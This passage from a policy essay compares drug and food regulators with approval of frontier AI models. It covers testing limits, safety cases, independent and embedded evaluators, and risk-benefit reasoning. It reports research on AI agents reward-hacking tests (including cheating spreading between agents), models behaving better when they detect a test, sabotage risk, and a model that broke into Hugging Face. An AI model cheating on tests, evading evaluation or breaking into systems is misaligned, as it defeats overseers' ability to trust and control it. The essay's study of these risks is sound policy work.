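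Other agents can have an even larger effect on how an agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that any work that passed the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low rate of cheating when an agent is tested alone therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate when it works in a team.

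A regulator can require the developer to state the exact version, tools and budget behind each result, and to test the strongest combination that customers are likely to use. New tests after any major change would also help. But the product may change after the test even if the developer does nothing, because some agents can acquire new tools and build up memories by themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* examines this risk.

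### From a score to actual harm

A benchmark score, like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, may be a poor guide to what happens to people. There is no agreed way to convert a cheating rate of 4.1%, or 12 successes on a simulated network, into an expected number of injuries or dollars lost. AISI has also warned, according to The Decoder, that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant, because they may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

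There is some reason to take low-stakes cheating seriously. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model will cause greater trouble when more is at stake. InternetUA reports that in August 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The experiments support a general link between cheating and more serious misbehavior, but they do not show how much harm to expect from a given score.

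Reports from real use could help show whether test results predict incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection does not record how often people used the agents without trouble, so researchers cannot calculate an incident rate from it. If developers shared their usage figures, researchers could check whether the models that cheat most in tests also cause the most incidents per million tasks. Trials with people, like the one in Active Site's laboratory, can test the connection directly for a few dangers, but they are slow.

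### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and it never takes a particular harmful action. By the rule of three, which drug reviewers use for rare side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that rate would produce 300,000 harmful actions daily. The actual number may be zero, but the test can't rule out either figure.

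To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion runs without a failure. AI developers have an advantage over drug developers here because they don't need to recruit patients. If a short request cost one cent to run and grade, three billion would cost $30 million, about as much as a cheap pivotal drug trial. For long tasks, at Zero Energy's median cost of $168 a run, 10,000 runs would cost $1.7 million and three billion would cost about $500 billion.

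More test runs help only if they resemble real use. Attackers look for requests that make the model fail, and ordinary tests may not include those requests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it could pass three billion runs and the results would still prove nothing about its behaviour outside tests.

Tests can prove that a model has an ability, and one genuine, well-documented success is enough. They can also show that one model cheats less than another under the same conditions. They provide weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a negative result means only that particular testers failed to find it with a particular budget. No number of runs can prove that a model will never do something. An approval law that required such proof would either block every model or encourage developers to overstate their evidence. A better law would set a maximum failure rate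 for a stated use and require other protections against the remaining failures.

### The safety case

Nuclear and offshore oil regulators have long used safety cases to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. In a safety case for an AI model, the company starts with a claim, such as "criminals are unlikely to use this model for a major cyberattack", and breaks it into smaller claims that it supports with evidence. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim.

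The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it lacks the dangerous ability, in which case its safeguards hardly matter. Zero Energy rules out that argument for the Astra models. OpenAI would have to argue instead that the models refuse most harmful requests, that vetting keeps criminals away from the less restricted version, that monitoring catches people who get past the refusals, and that thieves can't steal the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a few concern the company's staff and security more than the model.

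Developers have begun to write arguments of this kind. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of causing a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion but disputed parts of its reasoning. *Certified Safe* proposed a more formal process, with tests agreed during training, modelled on how American regulators certify aircraft. It lists creating reliable experiments for each requirement among its major challenges.

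Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer that has already set a launch date could easily make the same mistake. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the developer to state, before testing begins, which results would invalidate its safety case.

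## Who reviews the evidence, and how independent they are

The defence company QinetiQ was the independent reviewer of the Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading the underlying reports. Besides independence, reviewers need the time, skill and data to find mistakes, and the freedom to report them. The FDA, the EMA and EFSA approach these needs in different ways.

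The FDA's own specialists each review their part of the dossier and can rerun the company's analysis. A senior official weighs their reviews and can overrule them. The same team often follows a drug from its first human trial to approval, so it knows the evidence well but also spends years in contact with the company. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported that 15 of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the agency went on to work for or advise drug companies. That doesn't prove they had been lenient, since companies would want people with their knowledge anyway.

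For difficult cases, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to question the company in public and then vote. Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that the agency disagreed with its committees 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, usually because it was stricter. The public vote at least lets people see when officials overrule the experts. No committee member voted to accept the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked, but the FDA approved the drug in 2021, and three members resigned.

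The EMA draws its assessors from national regulators. Its committee for human medicines appoints one member as rapporteur, who leads the assessment, and a member from another country as co-rapporteur. Each works with a team at a national agency. They report to the full committee, whose other members comment and help decide what to ask the company. The committee then votes, and members who disagree with the majority can publish their reasons. A second team and some 30 other members therefore have a chance to catch one team's error, though few of those members are likely to have read the whole dossier.

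EFSA relies on panels of outside scientists, mostly from universities and public research institutes, with its own staff supporting them. Because the panels only estimate risks, they don't have to consider what a ban would cost. For pesticides, a national regulator writes the first draft and experts from other countries review it. Some panel members have worked with industry. EFSA publishes members' interests and keeps them off topics where it sees a conflict. In 2017 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 46% of panel members as having financial conflicts of interest, using a broader definition than EFSA's. Excluding everyone with industry links would remove some of the people who best understand how companies run their studies.

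### Money from the companies under review

Drug companies pay for most of the review of their products. The table uses 2026 budget figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) and the European Medicines Agency's *Funding*.

| Body or programme | Budget | Share from industry fees |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, whole agency | $7.07 billion | 51.5% |
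| FDA, human drugs | $2.50 billion | 73% |
| FDA, human foods | $1.19 billion | 1% |
| EMA | €615.5 million | 91.5% |

EFSA charges applicants nothing and gets nearly all its money from the EU budget.

Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and clear a backlog. A company now pays about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, whether the FDA approves or refuses it. The financial pressure on the agency comes from the programme as a whole, because Congress has to renew the main fee laws every five years and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry beforehand. Four major fee programmes expire by the end of the 2027 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review. The agency also depends increasingly on fees, which rose by 32% between 2021 and 2026 while its taxpayer funding rose by only 4%.

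The EMA passes some of its fees to the national agencies that supply its assessors. These payments are estimated at €240.4 million for 2026. The EMA's *Key figures in 2025* puts the 2025 payment at €234.67 million, a third more than in 2024. An agency that depends on this income could worry that it would get less work if it became known as slow or difficult. The EMA's committee appoints the rapporteurs, which protects them from companies that want to choose a lenient assessor.

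The AI Now Institute lists industry capture among the practical obstacles to FDA-style regulation of AI. Fees could make capture a bigger problem in AI than in medicine, because hundreds of companies pay the FDA, while an AI regulator might get most of its income from three or four developers. Congress could set the fee in law and direct the money to general government funds, so that the regulator's budget would not depend on any one developer.

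### Decisions just before a deadline

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within a fixed time. Since 1997 the target has been 10 months for most drugs and six months for those the agency considers a priority. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter (who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*), Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of how these targets affected decisions. As CTV News reported, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times. Drugs approved in those two months later had safety problems more often than drugs approved earlier or after the deadline.

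The first version of Carpenter's study put the rate of severe problems at 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others. He corrected the figures a few months later, after the FDA pointed out mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five of the FDA's most serious warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. The new rates amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so adding or removing a few drugs with severe problems would change them a lot.

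The FDA said it could not reproduce the original results. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's corrected figures put only 28% of drugs in that group, so the two sides were evidently sorting drugs differently. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, said the FDA could always refuse a drug if it had doubts.

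Hard cases may take longer and turn out to be riskier, which could explain some of the pattern without rushing. But drugs that missed the deadline had fewer problems, even though they were presumably hard cases too. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They suggest that deadlines leave less time for the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage the risks.

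Calendar deadlines, as well as fees, can lead regulators to hurry decisions. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more reports of hospitalisation and death. None of these studies is an experiment, but together they are good evidence that rushing lowers the quality of a review. An AI law with a fixed review period should therefore let the regulator stop the clock when evidence is missing, as the EMA does.

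### Politics at the FDA

Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccines centre, resigned under pressure in March 2025 and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of spreading misinformation. Days later the health department began dismissing about 3,500 FDA employees. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but many reviewers relied on the staff who left. Five people led the drug centre in 2025. One of them, George Tidmarsh, resigned in November after a company accused him of using his position to pursue a grudge against one of its directors, which he denied. His successor, Richard Pazdur, left the post after about three weeks.

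The agency's leaders also took over more of the scientific work. In 2025 they held panels on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy, with experts they had picked outside the usual advisory committee process. They also created a voucher that promised a decision in one or two months for drugs that served national priorities, which could include lower prices. In February 2026 Prasad's centre refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, reportedly against the advice of career staff. The FDA accepted the application about a week later. By early December the agency had its third leader of the year.

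Political interference at the FDA predates 2025. In 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, President Barack Obama's health secretary, overruled the agency when it was ready to let girls under 17 buy a morning-after pill without a prescription. Elected governments are entitled to set policy, and a regulator that nobody could overrule would also be dangerous. The problem arises when officials can change a scientific finding to suit a policy, or remove the people who made it. The European division of labour makes this harder to hide, because the scientists publish their opinion and politicians who disagree have to explain why. People can still question whose evidence the scientists have read.

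### Glyphosate and the companies' own studies

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that the chemical could damage DNA. Eight months later, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. In July 2023, after a second review, EFSA reported no "critical areas of concern", but listed gaps in the data, including on people's diets and water plants.

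IARC and EFSA disagree about glyphosate partly because IARC looks only for hazards, and puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate, while EFSA estimates the risk at the doses people encounter. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the European Chemicals Agency also assessed only the hazard and decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not qualify as a carcinogen.

IARC and the European regulators also used different evidence. IARC considers only public studies, and it looked at both pure glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it. The European regulators concentrated on pure glyphosate and also read the companies' unpublished studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency reached much the same conclusion as EFSA, and Charles Benbrook, an American researcher who has testified for people suing the manufacturer, compared the agency's evidence on DNA damage with IARC's. He reported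 in 2019 that about 70% of the published tests IARC used had found damage, compared with 1% of the companies' tests. Companies may avoid designs that are likely to find harm, but journals are also more likely to publish results that show an effect, so neither set is a neutral sample.

Studies of glyphosate in people have had mixed results. A 2018 study of about 54,000 American pesticide users found no overall link to cancer, while a 2019 analysis that combined several studies found more cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma among the most heavily exposed. In late 2023, EU member states twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval, and the Commission then renewed it until December 2033.

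In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted an influential 2000 review in which Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro had concluded that the weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to people. The journal's editor gave several reasons: employees of Monsanto, which made Roundup, might have helped write the review without being named; its conclusions about cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies; and the three men might have received undisclosed payments from the company. Lawsuits had made internal emails that suggested ghostwriting public in 2017, eight years before the retraction.

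The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. When the emails appeared, EFSA said they would not change its conclusion, because its experts had read the original studies and the disputed reviews were only two of about 700 references on toxicology. That defence is reasonable, and it strongly supports giving regulators raw data rather than summaries. A finding from 2019 is harder to dismiss. Researchers working for members of the European Parliament reported that the German agency behind the EU's 2015 draft had copied long passages from the companies' application, including the companies' judgements of published research. The agency replied that it had checked the material and that the practice was normal. If so, readers could not tell which judgements were the agency's own.

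### Government reviewers of AI

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, gained a role through Executive Order 14409 in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the Zero Energy test, is the best established of the three. None of them has resources or authority comparable to the FDA's.

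| Reviewer | Resources | Access to models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2024, under its earlier name | By agreement | None |
| NSA | Secret | By agreement, for up to 30 days before selected partners | None under the order |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement | None |
| FDA, human drugs | $2.5 billion in 2026 | Required by law | Can refuse approval |

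The FDA reviews far more products than there are frontier models, so an AI regulator would not need billions of dollars. Pay is a bigger problem, because the people best able to examine a frontier model can earn much more by building one. CAISI has also had to deal with leadership changes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would be its new director.

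The executive order leaves an unusual amount to the NSA's director, who sets the secret standard for dangerous cyber abilities and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the scheme's credibility because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also criticizes the order for having no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to the models.

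As a remedy, the federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency.

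The proposal would add some delay, but it would also add a second technical judgement to a process that has only one. It would do less to make the review independent of the government, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The FDA also writes detailed standards and applies them, so combining the two jobs is not necessarily disqualifying. But the FDA's standards are public, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Secrecy makes the NSA's double role much harder to check, even if there are good reasons not to publish a test of hacking ability.

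### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have tested models before release for several years. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risks, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as launch candidates. In early 2026 METR went further and examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

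The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for having outside evaluators watch development from inside AI companies. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. In September Amodei promised METR or a similar group "employee-like access" at Anthropic and compared this to regulators placing supervisors in banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

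Six METR employees started work at Anthropic in October, using the company's equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove confidential information. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, on narrower terms.

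| Assessor and company | Subject | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | No veto, but Anthropic can redact, and METR can say so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly resist control | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
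| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before publication, to allow time for responsible disclosure.

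Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and he considers Goodfire's job close to contract work. Goodfire also has a tie to an OpenAI competitor, Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

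Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Access to messages could matter a lot, because some of OpenAI's leaders didn't know about warning signs one of its teams saw before the Hugging Face break-in.

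Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, takes no payment from OpenAI for its six weeks there, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

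One of these terms seriously restricts Transluce, which can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. If an assessor under the same terms had discovered the capabilities of the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in beforehand, they could have told the board's committee but not the public.

The first results from Anthropic also show that the right to redact matters more when assessors have better access, because they learn more secrets. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence withheld. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes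 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under weaker terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report.

METR has disagreed with a company whose risk report it was reviewing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

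Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the work began that METR was too small and too close to the company. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. He also points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, which is the main difference between METR and a bank supervisor. METR's public disagreement partly answers the objection about its size and closeness to Anthropic, but not the one about its revocable authority.

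Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. The company's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it has a clear interest in the success of Anthropic's models.

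The FDA and EFSA also keep trade secrets out of the documents they publish, but they decide which confidentiality claims to accept. Anthropic decides this for its own secrets, and disputes at OpenAI go to its executives and a committee of its foundation's board. An approval law could give the regulator's staff the unredacted evidence and let the regulator decide what the public may see. It could also give assessors a legal right of access, so that a developer could not end an inspection because it disliked the findings.

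## How regulators decide whether a product is safe enough

Even honest reviewers who have seen all the evidence must decide how much risk to accept. Because any drug can cause harm, the FDA's guide for companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), defines a safe drug as one whose benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label describes. A drug that damages bone marrow can meet this standard as a cancer treatment but not as a cold remedy.

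FDA reviewers consider the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and ways to manage them. For each, they separate the evidence and its uncertainties from their conclusions. The final decision is a written judgement rather than a total score.

The FDA accepts more risk when a disease is serious and existing treatments don't help, and less when safer drugs exist or when healthy people will take the product to prevent illness. Because approval covers a stated use, the FDA can often approve a drug it would otherwise reject by narrowing that use, such as by lowering the dose or limiting the drug to patients whom other treatments haven't helped. It also accepts a serious risk more readily if patients can soon tell whether the drug is working, since those who get no benefit can stop taking it.

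The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks across the whole group of intended patients, which can frustrate individuals. If a drug would do more harm than good overall, and nobody can tell in advance who would benefit, the agency will refuse to approve it even though some patients would willingly accept the risk.

Usually the person who runs the risk also gets the benefit, but some products affect people who don't use them. For vaccines and other products against infectious disease, the FDA considers whether people will pass the infection on. For opioid painkillers, it takes into account misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed the drug.

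### Food, and the precautionary principle

EFSA has good reason to judge additives on safety alone. Making sweets brighter is a poor reason to accept illness, and everyone, including children, eats additives, often without knowing it and without a doctor's advice. The Commission and the member states consider usefulness separately. EU law allows an additive only if it meets a technological need and doesn't mislead consumers.

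Nitrites in cured meat show why someone has to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. They help prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, but can also form compounds that cause cancer. In 2023 EFSA warned that people's exposure to those compounds was a health concern. The European Commission lowered the permitted amounts of nitrite that year instead of banning it.

The precautionary principle lets EU authorities restrict a food before scientists have settled whether it is dangerous. Under Regulation 178/2002, an assessment must first identify a possible harm to health. The authorities may then take provisional measures while they wait for better evidence, but they must keep these measures proportionate and review them within a reasonable time.

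EU institutions treat the precautionary principle as more than a comparison of costs and benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on AI, cites a Commission statement from 2000 to that effect and the 2002 *Artegodan* judgment, in which an EU court said that public health must take precedence over economic interests. But the court ruled for the drug companies and annulled the Commission's order to withdraw their slimming drugs, partly because the authorities had changed their view of the drugs without new evidence. In another case that year, the same court said that a purely hypothetical risk could not justify a precautionary measure.

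*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the danger of an AI catastrophe justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence. It draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also wants governments to choose the cheapest effective way to reduce such a risk. Precaution gives governments a reason to act early, but no way to decide how long a delay is justified.

### The error that nobody sees

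A regulator can wrongly approve a harmful product or wrongly refuse a good one. When a harmful product is approved, some of the victims can be identified, and journalists and politicians ask why officials allowed it. Patients who die because a good drug was refused die of the disease they already had, so nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the libertarian foundation FEE, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, likewise argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious.

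The FDA does have an incentive to be too cautious, but companies and patient activists push it the other way. A company knows which of its drugs the FDA has refused and can pay to publicise the refusals. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency loosened its rules over the next few years. Judging whether the FDA is too cautious overall requires comparing the measured harm from delays with the measured harm from bad drugs.

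For AI, the difference in visibility could partly reverse. If one country held back a model, its citizens could see people elsewhere using it. A wrongful approval might be harder to see, because a criminal who used a model to plan an attack would have little reason to reveal it.

### A worked decision

Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being harmful. It is worth 10 to society if it is good and costs society 100 if it is harmful. The units could be millions of dollars. A regulator could approve it at once, or first run a test that catches 80% of harmful products and passes 90% of good ones. The expected values are:

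- Approve at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5
- Test, and approve if it passes: 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 8.55 − 1 = 7.55

The test prevents 4 in expected harm, but it sometimes rejects a good product, for an average loss of 0.95. It is therefore worth running if the total loss from the delay and the test itself is less than 3.05.

Now suppose the harm would cost 1,000.

| Decision | Value if harm costs 100 | Value if harm costs 1,000 |
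|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | 4.5 | −40.5 |
| Test, and approve if it passes | 7.55 | −1.45 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

With the higher cost, the regulator should refuse the product even if it passes. A pass cuts the chance of harm from 5% to about 1.2%, but approval makes sense only below about 1%. To change the answer, the regulator needs a test that catches more harmful products. If the test catches a share *c* of them and still passes 90% of good ones, approval after a pass is worthwhile when:

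8.55 − 50 × (1 − *c*) > 0

Therefore, *c* must exceed about 83%. As the possible harm grows, the regulator has to give more weight to what the test misses and less to how long the test takes.

### Different standards for different diseases

Raising the significance threshold for drug trials, which is usually 2.5%, makes regulators less likely to reject an effective drug but more likely to approve an ineffective one. Lowering it does the reverse. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the threshold that would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

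In an earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) scored the severity of each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data on deaths and disability. They used this score as the harm to each patient of rejecting a drug that works. They set the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work at 0.07 for every disease, which was the average harm from medical treatment.

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
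|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug harms each patient about ten times as much as wrongly approving one, so the regulator should accept a higher risk of wrongful approval. For prostate cancer, a wrongful rejection does slightly less harm than a wrongful approval. The best trial for a very severe disease is also smaller, because each extra patient in the trial delays a drug that others need.

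These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs in such trials work. If so, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed at the 27.9% threshold would be useless. If only one drug in ten worked, the figure would be 72%. The calculation also ignores that a looser threshold would encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. The severity scores are averages, so a man with advanced prostate cancer might reasonably want a much looser standard than 1.2%.

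The standard should still depend on the stakes, and the FDA partly follows this principle. For example, it accepts smaller trials for serious rare diseases, though it still requires substantial evidence that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of changing the statistical threshold in the FDA's published descriptions of its faster review programmes. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) discusses draft guidance the FDA has since issued on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence.

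### How quickly to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

A drug trial ends in a decision about one product. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt something like generative AI. In their economic model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology only when:

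extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is going to happen, and *η* is the chance that the industry could not switch back to the old technology. *L* is the long-run loss to an industry stuck with the new technology.

In one model of a new technology, the probability that the technology is capable of causing a disaster starts at 20%. If it is, a disaster occurs at a rate of 5% a year. Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring, and after 20 such years the 20% has fallen to about 8%. In this model, industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

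Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and that this damage exceeds the value of what the technology produces. If the damage is small, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead. The 40-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody knows the right value of *μ* or *L*.

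They also assume that society learns about the danger by waiting. Gans (2024) examined the case in which people learn by using the technology. This can justify faster adoption if they can still reverse it. Some AI harms seem to fit this case, since millions of users find faults that a few testers miss. But learning through use would be unacceptable for harms such as an attack with biological weapons.

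Acemoglu and Lensman favour letting low-risk industries use a technology freely while barring high-risk industries from using it until it has proved fairly safe. A single licence for an AI model can't do this, because a school and a power station may use the same model. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also supports limits on use that change over time, but only when the regulator's own view of the danger changes, not when a company merely says it has learned more.

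### Approval or liability?

If developers had to pay for all the harm their models caused, they might test carefully even if they didn't need approval to release them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this works when the developer and society agree about the risk, but not when the developer is more optimistic, because it then expects to pay too little.

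In the earlier example, suppose a developer receives the full value of a good product and must pay the full 100 for a harmful one, but thinks the chance of harm is 1% when it is really 5%. It expects 8.9 from releasing the product at once and 8.71 from testing it first, so it will skip a test that is worth 3.05 to society, even though it is liable for all the harm.

A tax paid in advance could correct for this optimism, but the government would have to know what each developer really believed, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they were to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour approval in two stages. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator allows release to a limited number of people, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product for everyone or withdraw it. When there is little uncertainty, the regulator allows full release immediately.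 They compare the first stage to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026.

Their result depends on three assumptions that may not hold for frontier models. The first is that harm grows with the number of users, so a small release does little damage. But the model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. The second is that the regulator can reverse the release. If it can't, as with open-weight models, limited release loses its purpose, and the regulator must allow or forbid the product at the start. The third is that society's welfare can be measured using the regulator's beliefs about risk. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy that is best by this measure will block good products.

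Small changes in such models can change the resulting advice. In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, and recommended combining testing with liability. The 2026 version gives approval the main role, though it still finds that liability works well when developers know more about the risks than regulators do and the two sides largely agree.

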